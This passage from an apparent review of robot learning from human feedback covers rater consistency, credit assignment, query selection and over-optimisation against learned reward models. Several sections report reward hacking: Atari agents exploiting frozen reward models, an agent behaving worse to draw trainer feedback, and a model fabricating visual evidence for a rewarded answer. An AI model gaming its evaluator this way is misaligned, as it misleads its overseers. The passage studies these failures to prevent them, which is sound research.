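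*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) keeps each person's answers separate. Ten participants chose, for each of 1,800 scenes, which of five acceptable actions they would want a robot to take. In a scene with a wheelchair user at a crowded tourist attraction, one participant wanted the robot to protect the person's safety, give information about access and ask before helping. Most of the tested models chose a general guided tour unless they also received that participant's questionnaire answers.

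Information about the participant improved the predictions of all 18 models by 2 to 17 points on a 100-point measure. Some of that gain comes from reporting whichever part of the questionnaire worked best for each person and model. The study also exaggerates how much people in general differ, because the researchers recruited 20 people and kept the 10 whose questionnaire answers were furthest apart.

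Zhang and colleagues showed each participant 20 of the scenes twice to distinguish unusual preferences from careless answers. Someone who makes the same unusual choice both times probably means it, while someone who changes their answer may not have a firm preference. However, repeating scenes can't establish whether people understood the question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could be perfectly consistent, and the researcher would find the misunderstanding only by asking them how they understood the word.

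## How fast human judgements come

Someone who judges a robot reliably can still be too slow to help it learn. Speed can refer to feedback delay, the number of judgements per hour, or turnaround. Feedback delay is the time between a behaviour and the judgement of it. If a person says "bad" half a second after a robot drops a cup, the robot has already begun another movement, and the algorithm may attribute the judgement to that movement instead. The number of judgements per hour limits the reward model's training data. Turnaround is the time between a change in the policy and people's judgements of the changed policy. Until those judgements arrive, the reward model's scores for any new behaviour are guesses.

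DeepMind's raters marked specific moments in recordings of the playhouse agent, so their marks were just as useful if they watched a week late. But the agent couldn't improve until the researchers had used the marks to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning. An agent that gets live feedback can improve within minutes, but its algorithm has to infer which action the person was judging.

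### Finding the action behind a reaction

TAMER, the 2008 method that learns to predict a person's praise, spreads each signal over several recent actions. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, explain how. The designer chooses a probability density *f*(*x*) for the person's reaction time *x*. An action that took place between *a* and *b* seconds before the signal receives

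credit = ∫ₐᵇ *f*(*x*) d*x*

which is the probability that the person was reacting to that action. Suppose a robot acts ten times a second and a person presses "good" (+1). With a plausible density, the credits might be:

| Time of the action before the press | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0–0.2 seconds (two actions) | 0 |
| 0.2–0.3 seconds | 0.10 |
| 0.3–0.4 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.4–0.5 seconds | 0.30 |
| 0.5–0.6 seconds | 0.20 |
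| 0.6–0.7 seconds | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 seconds | 0.05 |

The last two actions get no credit because nobody reacts that fast. If the person presses again 0.2 seconds later, the action with a credit of 0.30 is by then 0.6–0.7 seconds old and gains another 0.10. TAMER adds the two credits and trains its model of the person's feedback to predict 0.40 for that action in that situation.

The algorithm credits most of the praise to actions the person wasn't praising. This does little harm if the neighbouring actions vary between attempts, because the errors then average out. But if the robot always opens its gripper and then immediately pulls back its arm, the algorithm can't determine which of the two actions the person liked.

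The choice of density also matters. Deep TAMER, a 2018 neural-network version of TAMER, treated all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. At ten actions a second, that range covers 38 actions, each with less than 3% of the probability. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Deep TAMER on fast-moving games and narrowed the range to 0.2–1 second, which covers eight actions with 12.5% each.

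Despite the delay, live feedback can teach quickly. The facial-feedback study's first author used TAMER to train an agent on a version of *Super Mario Bros*, and the agent reached 120 points within 12 games. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed about 500 games to reach a similar score. A more specialised algorithm needed about 50, but eventually reached almost 150 points, which the TAMER agent did not. The trainer was an expert, so museum visitors or customers might have taken longer.

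### When feedback is late or missing

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) measured the harm from delayed feedback, using a program in place of a person to give it. An agent moved through a small maze, and the program gave +1 for each move that brought it closer to the goal and −1 for any other. When feedback was immediate, an agent that added these numbers to the maze's own reward did better than one without feedback. This advantage disappeared when the program responded one move late 60% of the time and two moves late 10% of the time. An agent that steps towards the goal and then away may receive the praise for the first step just after the second, and so learn the wrong move.

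The proposed method, DQN-TAMER, uses separate networks for the two kinds of reward. One predicts the human's feedback, allowing for delay, and the other estimates the return from the maze's own reward. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. The weight on human feedback shrinks by 0.01% at every step, reaching 37% of its initial value after 10,000 steps, so human feedback guides early exploration and the maze's reward gradually gains influence.

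Less frequent feedback slowed every method that used it, especially Deep TAMER. When the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, whereas DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the maze. Stopping feedback early is a realistic test, because Li and colleagues report that people in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. In one of those studies, the agent deliberately behaved worse whenever its trainer became less attentive, which drew more feedback but left the agent performing worse in the end.

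DQN-TAMER could work without the person because the maze had a programmed reward. A request to put a cup "near me" has no programmed reward, so a learned model has to supply the judgements after the person leaves.

### Ten minutes of live guidance

In GUIDE, a person watches the agent play and moves a mouse pointer up and down a scale to rate it continuously. The system shifts all ratings back in time by a fixed amount, two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games, then adds them to the game's own reward. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the ratings. After ten minutes the person leaves, and this network supplies the ratings for another ten minutes of training.

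Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no experience of the games or the algorithm. Most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. The agent had to find a treasure in one maze game and catch a fleeing opponent in the other. GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same reinforcement learning algorithm achieved without human ratings, and GUIDE reached that algorithm's level in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat the improved Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

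The comparison with Deep TAMER doesn't isolate the effect of continuous ratings, because GUIDE also learned from the game's own reward, while Deep TAMER learned only from the person's feedback.

Before the games, the participants took six short cognitive tests. Participants with higher scores tended to train better agents (*p* = 0.001), and two tests of reasoning about rotated and interlocking shapes were the best predictors. In the chasing game, people with faster reflexes also trained better agents. The fixed shift may partly explain this. The agents made roughly two decisions a second, so if someone reacts half a second faster or slower than the system assumes, it assigns their rating to the neighbouring decision.

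In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the same 50 people's ratings and found that individuals often scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They suggest that people raise their standards as the agent improves, much as the dog trainers in an earlier section did. Ratings a few seconds apart should be more comparable, so Pref-GUIDE takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and turns them into 45 comparisons, one for each possible pair. It treats differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties, then trains a reward model on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

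Converting ten ratings into 45 pairwise comparisons removes the effect of slow changes in the person's standards, though the comparisons are not independent. Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 trainers who had scored highest on the cognitive tests, but with all 50 trainers it did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure. Comparing nearby ratings can't help much if the ratings are careless.

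A second version therefore trains one reward model per person and lets the models vote on each pair. The reward model that learned from these votes did best with both groups of trainers, and in the maze games it outperformed a reward that experts had written by hand. Pooling everyone's data worked better in bowling but worse in the mazes. The voting version also takes far more human work. Fifty people giving ten minutes each provide more than eight hours of feedback, whereas each GUIDE agent learned from one person's ten minutes.

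### How much people have to watch

The playhouse reward model needed much more. DeepMind's raters marked 364,690 episodes of five minutes each:

364,690 × 5 / 60 ≈ 30,400 hours

With an average of 1.2 raters per episode, each watching it once at normal speed, the viewing would take about 36,500 hours, or 18 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Finishing in a reasonable time requires many people working in parallel.

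Studies of single tasks need far less human time. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) taught simulated robots new movements by having people compare one-second clips, which took at most an hour of human time per movement.

| Task | Judgements | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Swing a pole on a cart | 50 comparisons | Lee and colleagues |
| Do a backflip | 50 comparisons | Lee and colleagues |
| Wave one leg of a four-legged robot | 200 comparisons | Lee and colleagues |
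| Do a backflip | 900 comparisons | Christiano and colleagues |
| Stack two blocks | 1,201 sketched reward curves | Cabi and colleagues |
| Put toast on a plate | 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs | Torne and colleagues |
| Follow spoken-style requests in a playhouse | 5.1 million marks | DeepMind |

These budgets can't be used to rank the methods. A backflip is one movement, while the playhouse model had to judge attempts at whatever a person might ask for. The researchers also made the comparisons for both backflips themselves, and they knew what they were looking for.

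All of these budgets are small relative to the training they support, because a reward model uses each judgement many times. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. This reuse also multiplies mistakes, so if a person overlooks a spilled drink once, the model may reward spills in thousands of attempts.

### Rescoring old experience

PEBBLE gets more out of each comparison by reusing the agent's past experience. Many reinforcement learning algorithms store what the agent saw, what it did and what reward it received, and learn from these records repeatedly. When the reward is learned, the stored rewards go out of date as the reward model changes. For example, if an early reward model gave 0.8 for lifting a full cup at an angle and new comparisons lower that to −0.5, an algorithm that still uses the old 0.8 will keep training the robot to tilt the cup.

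Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem of outdated rewards by using algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, which requires a lot of new practice. PEBBLE instead recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. This takes computing time but no human time, and it improved performance considerably in a test on a four-legged walking robot.

PEBBLE also prepares the agent before anyone judges it. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent earns a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen:

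*r* = log(distance to the *k*-th most similar earlier situation)

It therefore has a range of movements to show, and people don't have to choose between two clips of random twitching.

When a program made the judgements, PEBBLE needed 1,400 comparisons on three walking and running tasks to match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A rebuilt version of the 2017 method did not match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. The two systems used different reinforcement learning algorithms, but the comparison is reasonably fair because each was measured against its own counterpart. PEBBLE was also used to correct a faulty programmed reward. An agent trained on that reward got top scores while walking on one leg, and it learned to use both from 200 human comparisons.

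### The most informative question

If people can answer only 50 questions, the choice of questions matters. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of clips for which several reward models gave different predictions. But a pair can be hard to predict because it is also hard for a person to judge.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical robot that must learn how fast to reach for a plate, given only that the person's favourite speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would divide the possibilities most evenly, but nobody watching the robot could see the difference.

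They propose choosing the question with the highest expected information instead:

expected information = H(answer) − average H(answer | preferences)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a choice with even odds and 0 for a certain one. The first term measures how unsure the robot is of the answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew what the person wanted. For 4.9 against 5.1, both terms are close to 1 bit, so the robot would learn almost nothing from asking. For 2 against 8, the robot is equally unsure, but the person might choose the option they prefer 95% of the time. The second term is then 0.29 bits, and the robot would learn 0.71 bits from asking.

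A popular earlier rule, volume removal, lacks the second term. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical clips, because the two answers are then perfectly evenly matched. The rule had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring pair usually got stuck on a lower-scoring but more useful one. In their user study with a real robot, people found the new rule's questions easier. The formula can also be used to decide when to stop asking questions, which is when none of those remaining would provide enough information to justify asking it.

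Zhou and Biyik extended this approach to neural networks in 2026. To calculate expected information, a system needs many reward models that fit the answers so far. Training each one separately is slow, so the person has to wait for the next question. Their method describes the plausible models with 200 numbers instead of thousands of network weights, and updates those numbers after each answer without revisiting earlier ones. It ran about five times as fast as training five separate networks.

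The study tried three rules for choosing comparisons, with up to 60 comparisons per task. Expected information was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five methods tested. However, policies trained on the resulting rewards all performed about equally well, so choosing better questions didn't visibly improve behaviour. Most of the answers came from a program. When a crowd of real people answered instead, none of the methods predicted preferences well, probably because the people wanted different things.

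### Making the answers easier

Choosing well among existing clips doesn't help if they all look alike. This often happens late in training, when each policy is a slight variation on the last. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) measured how people's ability to choose declines as clips become more similar. Five people watched pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and said which was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt. They pressed "Can't decide" about 60% of the time for the most closely matched pairs. Once the difference was large enough, they always gave an answer and were always right.

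People took about seven seconds per answer on average. At that rate, an hour would produce about 510 usable answers on clearly different pairs and about 200 on the closest pairs, where up to a fifth of the usable answers would be wrong.

DAPPER trains a network to predict whether people will be able to choose between two behaviours. It uses the network to select pairs for comparison and to reward new policies for behaving in distinguishable ways. It trains each new policy from scratch so that the previous policy's behaviour doesn't carry over. In simulation, DAPPER needed about a tenth as many comparisons as earlier methods. It could also learn from GPT-5's answers, which were 85% accurate on DAPPER's pairs but only 62% accurate on those of a standard method.

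The training runs used a simulated judge that compared at most six measurements, such as body height and the timing of the steps, and they still needed hundreds of comparisons. Real viewers might also care about smoothness or style, which the simulated judge did not measure. Rewarding policies too strongly for being different also slowed learning, because they moved away from behaviour that did well in the judge's comparisons.

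### Robots that practise while people are away

DAPPER's timings also show that a person who judges quickly may spend most of the session waiting. Each round took 13 to 14 minutes, but a person would need just over one minute to give the ten answers. Asking more often doesn't always save time. When Kadokawa and colleagues cut the training between rounds of a standard method to a tenth, total time fell by 60%. Cutting it further made total time rise again, because the method needed more rounds and spent most of its time collecting answers.

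Another option is to let the robot continue without waiting. In Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, the robot practises alone and sends its experience to a website. Whenever they have time, remote workers look at two situations the robot has reached and say which is closer to the goal. Their system, called GEAR, uses the answers to learn a distance to the goal and works like this:

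1. The robot collects situations it has reached before and discards those it probably can't reach from where it is now.
2. It picks one of the rest as a sub-goal, favouring those that people's answers place closer to the final goal.
3. It tries to get there and records what happened.
4. Once it reaches the final goal, it swaps the goal and the starting point and practises the way back, so nobody has to reset the scene.

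The policy learns from these attempts by treating wherever the robot ended up as if that had been the goal. A failed attempt to put a cup on a shelf still shows how to put it on the table below. Human answers therefore influence where the robot explores, but they don't directly reward its actions. A wrong answer wastes some practice but doesn't teach the policy anything false, and a late answer remains valid because the goal hasn't changed. Balsells and colleagues report that GEAR learned tasks in simulation and on real robots.

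The method can tolerate delay because it asks people only about situations, not about how the robot reached them. People can tell from two photographs which cup is closer to the shelf, but not which robot carried its cup more gently.

### Quick or careful

None of these studies had the same people judge the same clips both quickly and carefully, so none directly measures how much haste lowers the quality of judgements. The formula for random errors in the previous section gives a rough estimate. If a share ε of answers is wrong, each answer carries about (1 − 2ε)² as much information as an error-free one when the choice is close. Suppose a rater who takes 5 seconds is wrong 15% of the time and one who takes 15 seconds is wrong 5% of the time.

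| | Quick rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per hour | 720 | 240 |
| Value of each answer | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Value of an hour's work, in perfect answers | 353 | 194 |
| Value of 240 answers | 118 | 194 |

The quick rater is more useful than the careful one when there are always more clips to judge, as in a simulator, but less useful when a real robot has produced only 240 pairs.

Deciding faster saves little time on long tasks. Someone who has spent three minutes watching a robot fold a shirt would do better to answer several questions about the same video, as Torne and colleagues' annotators did, than to decide in 5 seconds instead of 15. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are random. But a rater in a hurry may miss the same small thing every time, such as a gripper that squeezes too hard, and collecting more answers wouldn't correct that.

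## What happens when an agent is optimised against a learned judge

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not a person would agree with the score. If a reward model does not penalise a gripper for squeezing too hard, a policy trained on it may squeeze even harder. Over-optimisation is training that raises the reward model's score while the behaviour gets worse by human standards, overall or in some respect.

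This can happen even when the reward model agrees closely with people on recorded behaviour. Agreement is an average over what the recorded policies did, and training changes what the policy does. The policy may start doing things nobody has judged, for which the scores are guesses. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the reliability of any cheap substitute for a human judge depends on how far its training data are from the behaviour it later judges. The policy may also do familiar things more or less often. An error that affects one recording in a hundred barely changes the agreement figure, but matters a great deal if training makes that behaviour thirty times as common.

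### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents copied human players at nine Atari games, then improved by learning from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. Normally the system collected new comparisons throughout training. In a separate test, the researchers froze the reward model from a successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

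Using a finished reward model didn't help significantly in any of the games, though it ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained with continuing comparisons. Their predicted reward climbed while their game scores collapsed, because they had found loopholes in the reward model. Human error is an unlikely explanation, since in most of the study's experiments a program made the comparisons using the true game score.

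Agents trained with continuing comparisons sometimes found loopholes too, and their game scores dipped while the predicted reward rose. But clips of these exploits were then sent for comparison and lost, so the reward model learned to score the exploits lower. Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation persisted only when they froze the reward model. Fresh judgements probably also helped in the playhouse, where a second round of marks made the tower-building agent more reliable.

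Fresh judgements work only if the person giving them recognises the problem. Contractors in the Atari study tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Their answers produced rewards that trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

### A penalty for leaving the initial policy

Another common defence is to penalise the policy for moving away from its initial version. Liu and colleagues explain that without such a penalty, a language model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. With the penalty, training maximises

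average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ initial policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's executions. A large β keeps the two policies close.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one execution to another gains nothing, so reward − β log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every execution. Rearranging gives

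new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and achieves very little the rest of the time. A reward model scores these outcomes 0.80, 0.75 and 0.20, and β is 0.5.

| Outcome | Old frequency | exp(reward / 0.5) | Product | New frequency |
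|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.17 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.14 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.69 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

The robot succeeds twice as often, but it also opens the wrong drawer nearly twice as often, even though the reward model correctly scored that outcome below success. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the policy's overall average, which here is only 0.38.

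The order of the top two scores matters more as the penalty weakens. At a β of 0.02, the robot succeeds 94% of the time and opens the wrong drawer 6% of the time. But if the reward model had scored success at 0.75 and the wrong drawer at 0.80, success would rise to 42% at a β of 0.1 and then fall to 9% at 0.02, where the robot would open the wrong drawer 91% of the time. A researcher who looked only at the result for 0.1 would think training was going well.

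### Opening the wrong drawer

Trained robot policies show the same pattern. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres, with the upper drawer already partly open. They counted a wrong-drawer failure when the robot failed at its task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. The initial policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time.

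They trained this policy on the success probability that Robometer, a general-purpose robot reward model, gave at the end of each execution. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the true signal, the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each training run used 5,040 executions, and they then ran each trained policy through the same 512 tests. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

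| Source of reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, final score | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, its developers' step-by-step recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last row rules out the explanation that a robot that gets better at pulling drawers inevitably pulls the wrong one more often. Three more runs with Robometer and three more with the true signal gave similar results.

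The extra wrong-drawer failures came mostly from attempts that had previously achieved little. In a related study with a different initial policy, Luo and colleagues compared the result of each test before and after five runs of Robometer training. Ordinary failures became successes in 302 cases and wrong-drawer failures in 189. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures.

The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, without any further training. Each row covers 120 trials.

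| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 points higher after training on Robometer than after training on the true signal, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. These policies failed most of the time. If a policy had few ordinary failures left, its success and wrong-drawer rates would have less room to rise together.

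A rising success rate can hide other faults. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a chart-reading model that received a high reward for a correct answer even though it had fabricated the visual evidence for it.

### A good average

Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test. On the initial policy's executions, it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.850 (guessing gives 0.5). But its AUROC was only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-drawer failures alone.

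The overall figure hid this weakness because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. Against the other 352, Robometer scored 0.914:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

After training on Robometer, about a third of the failures involved the wrong drawer. If the two component figures stayed the same, this change in the mix of failures would by itself lower the overall figure to about 0.78.

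Robometer distinguished between kinds of task but not between drawers. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", every score fell almost to zero. They also rescored them with an instruction to open the top drawer. The videos in which the robot had opened that drawer, which were failures under the original instruction, went from an average score of 0.62 to 0.60, while those in which it had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75. RoboReward made the same mistake, although its developers had included many videos with deliberately mismatched instructions in its training data.

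### Predicting the failure before training

The reweighting formula requires only the initial policy's executions and their scores, so researchers can use it before training. Luo and colleagues did this for a second simulated task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. The researchers therefore predicted that training with a near-red decoy would make the robot favour the second position, which would be harmful only when the decoy was in that position.

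| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | More common | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

Training on the true signal eliminated wrong stacks in all three arrangements. In the last arrangement, Robometer distinguished the blue decoy from the target more easily. Because the policy chose the same position for both decoys, distinguishing the blue one was enough to steer the policy towards the target.

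These predictions also depended on knowing how the policy behaved. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other outcome, so the researchers compared its score with the overall average. In the stacking task, a wrong stack mainly replaces a correct one, so they compared those two scores. Using the overall average there would have given a false alarm for the second arrangement, where wrong stacks scored about 0.52 and the average was 0.34. Anyone applying the check to a new task has to work out which outcomes are likely to replace one another.

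With the right comparison, the check was correct in all nine studies where the researchers used it, and they had made seven of the predictions before training. It needs between 120 and 512 executions, few enough for a person to watch and label if there is no simulator. But it covers only types of failure that someone has thought to name and that the initial policy already produces. It probably wouldn't have warned Ibarz and colleagues about loopholes that their agents discovered during training.

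### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also used the simulator to repair the reward. After each execution, they restored the eight scenes that Robometer would score, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered the images again. If the robot had wrongly pulled the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its starting position. The average score for wrong-drawer failures in the initial policy's executions fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes hardly changed.

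Training on the repaired reward raised success at the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the most harm, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the repaired policies succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer less than half as often, in 10.8% of trials.

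Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre did not help either. The initial policy had slightly nudged another drawer in nearly all its successes, and success fell from 17% to 5% under this rule.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore and edit the scene, so it doesn't work for training on a real robot. It also removes only the credit earned by moving objects the request doesn't name. If a robot spills the cup it was asked to carry, the spill stays in the image and Robometer may still overlook it. Some requests require the robot to move objects they don't name. For "bring me a cup", the reset could close the cupboard door that the robot had to open.

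### Distance, ensembles and real failures

Stopping training earlier would not have solved the wrong-drawer problem. In the study with the second initial policy, 10 rounds of Robometer training raised success by 1.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 0.7 points. After 40 rounds, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Policies trained on a better reward moved slightly further from the initial policy without opening the wrong drawer more often. Staying close to the initial policy can keep a policy away from unfamiliar behaviour, where the reward model is least reliable, but it doesn't remove failures that the initial policy already makes.

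In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) train models that generate videos of robots. They argue that keeping such models close to their training data also has a drawback, because it prevents them from exploring different movements. They also found that some videos earned high scores because blur hid physical errors or because there was hardly any movement. Their judge describes what is visible before it receives the instruction, and withholds credit if it can't verify an essential part of the task. They acknowledge that results on the clips they used to develop this judge don't show how well it handles new ones.

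Another safeguard is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. If three models score an unfamiliar movement 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the system can use the lowest score as the reward or respond to the disagreement by asking a person. This should help when the models make different mistakes. It would have done little for the drawer, because both models scored failures about as high as successes. Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures 0.61 on average and successes 0.64, while RoboReward gave both 0.95. Tian and colleagues point out a related problem with uncertainty estimates in general, which is that a model trained only on successes has no examples from which to learn how often it accepts failures.

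Using ensembles to choose what to ask people also hasn't reliably helped. Ibarz and colleagues found that showing judges the clips on which several models disagreed worked no better than showing them random clips, and it slowed the reward model's updates.

Training a judge on real failures worked better. Luo and colleagues fitted a small success classifier to 384 labelled drawer executions, most from policies used in earlier training experiments. It gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for all executions. Training the second initial policy against this classifier raised success by 15.8 points and left the wrong-drawer rate about the same. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's made no clear difference to either outcome.

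The simulator provided these labels, but a person could easily have labelled 384 videos. However, the classifier judges only one task, and real failures are still too scarce to train a general-purpose reward model the same way.

### Selecting executions and shaping behaviour

When a system chooses among finished executions, only their order matters, so a success could score 0.80 or 0.76 against 0.75 for the wrong drawer and still win. In the earlier example, a system that picks the highest-scoring of ten independent attempts would end up with a success whenever there was at least one:

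1 − 0.83¹⁰ = 0.84

It would choose a wrong-drawer failure 13% of the time. Selection also adds no new behaviour for the reward model to misjudge.

Selecting only the highest-scoring attempts can still favour failures. Luo and colleagues used Robometer to rank 20,992 drawer executions from the second initial policy and policies trained from it. About 30% of the executions succeeded and 17% opened the wrong drawer, but 13 of the 16 highest-scoring executions had opened the wrong drawer. Robometer would have been much more useful for discarding poor attempts, because ordinary failures had an average score of only 0.14.

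Shaping gives the policy a reward at every step, so the scores have to be right throughout an execution. In Robometer's published recipe, the robot loses a point per step, gains a fraction of a point for predicted progress, and stops once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer executions, the stopping rule would have stopped 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. On average, it would have stopped the failures at step 236 of 300 and the successes at step 295, perhaps because the upper drawer was already partly open.

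Opening the wrong drawer would therefore have saved the robot about 60 steps' worth of penalties. Under this recipe, a success earned more than a wrong-drawer failure in only about one pair in eight, compared with one in five when Robometer gave a single score at the end. The recipe also led to a smaller gain in success than the final score did in the main experiment, though with only three runs the difference could be due to chance.

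In their survey of robot reward models, Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward model must be more accurate the more strongly a system optimises against it. They suggest testing a judge first on choosing between candidates and rejecting known bad behaviour, then on limited policy updates, and only then on full training. None of the 27 judges they tested met the requirements for reward shaping.

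## Which tasks suit human judgement

A better reward model is little help if people can't judge the task in the first place. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's playhouse study, limits its case for learned rewards to situations that people can judge "naturally, intuitively, and quickly". That is sensible but hard to apply to a new task, because a quick and natural judgement can still be wrong, as when people approved of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The evidence so far suggests six more specific conditions:

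- The judge can see the outcome.
- Judging the task is much easier than doing it.
- Competent judges agree.
- A judgement of one moment predicts the final result.
- The agent is already good enough for people to tell its better attempts from its worse ones.
- No cheaper exact check exists.

Few tasks meet all six. When a task fails one, a different question or an extra sensor is sometimes enough to fix it.

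### Seating a peg by touch

When a robot pushes a peg into a tight hole, its fingers hide much of what matters from view. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward model that uses camera images with one that uses fingertip sensors, which measure how the fingertips deform on contact. In a simulated gear assembly, the visual score rose quickly but stopped rising once the gripper reached the object, while the tactile score kept rising until the robot succeeded.

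The tactile model for the real robot learned from 40 successful and 40 failed demonstrations, with elapsed-time labels like ReWiND's. A person labelled the policy's training recordings as successes or failures. Adding the tactile score to those labels raised success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%, but raised success at inserting a peg by only 10 percentage points.

Policies also have difficulty judging contact from camera images alone. In *ContactDP* (2026), a robot that plugged in connectors using only vision succeeded 40–70% of the time, depending on the connector. Adding force and touch sensing raised this to 96–100%. A person might learn more from the same images than the policy did, but probably not enough to tell which push was helping.

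*Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (Wu, Si et al., 2026) used vision and touch to choose a robot's actions as it worked. Robometer scored predicted camera images, and a second model scored predicted touch against phrases such as "grasp lightly". With vision alone, the robot tended to go for the right cup or hole but could then spill the liquid or misalign the peg. Touch was no better than vision at ranking whole attempts. Robometer's rankings matched people's on 70% of pairs for insertion and 100% for transferring liquid with a pipette, compared with 70% and 80% for the touch model. Touch seems to be more useful for correcting the next few actions.

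A person can reliably judge whether a peg has been inserted properly by tugging at it. For this kind of task, it makes sense to have people label the result in person and use sensors to assess the contact during insertion.

### Small spills and unknown facts

Pouring partly fails the last condition, because scales measure the amount better than people do. *FlowVLA* (2026) weighs what the robot pours and requires the amount to be within 10% of the target. But a robot can pour the right amount into a glass and still spill some beside it, so the study also rules out excessive spillage.

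People can judge spillage if the question is easy enough. *Robot Pouring* (2025) points out that counting spilled sweets is much easier than counting spilled grains of rice, and that a yes-or-no label for spillage is easier than either. But that label doesn't distinguish one drop from half a glass. Asking whether the spill needs wiping up would be almost as quick and closer to what people care about.

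Judging a factual answer is not always easier than producing it. Suppose someone asks a robot whether there is any milk left, and the robot says yes. To judge the answer, they would have to look in the fridge themselves. If they approve answers that merely sound right, the reward model will learn to reward plausible answers even when they are false.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for feedback after the person has seen the consequences, or a simulation of them, and gives a theoretical argument that this generally reduces misalignment. Waiting is easy in the milk example, since the person will eventually open the fridge. It is less practical when the consequences take months, and a simulation helps only if it gets the relevant facts right. Human feedback is unnecessary when a program can look up the answer, as in a simulated house.

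### A legged robot's gait

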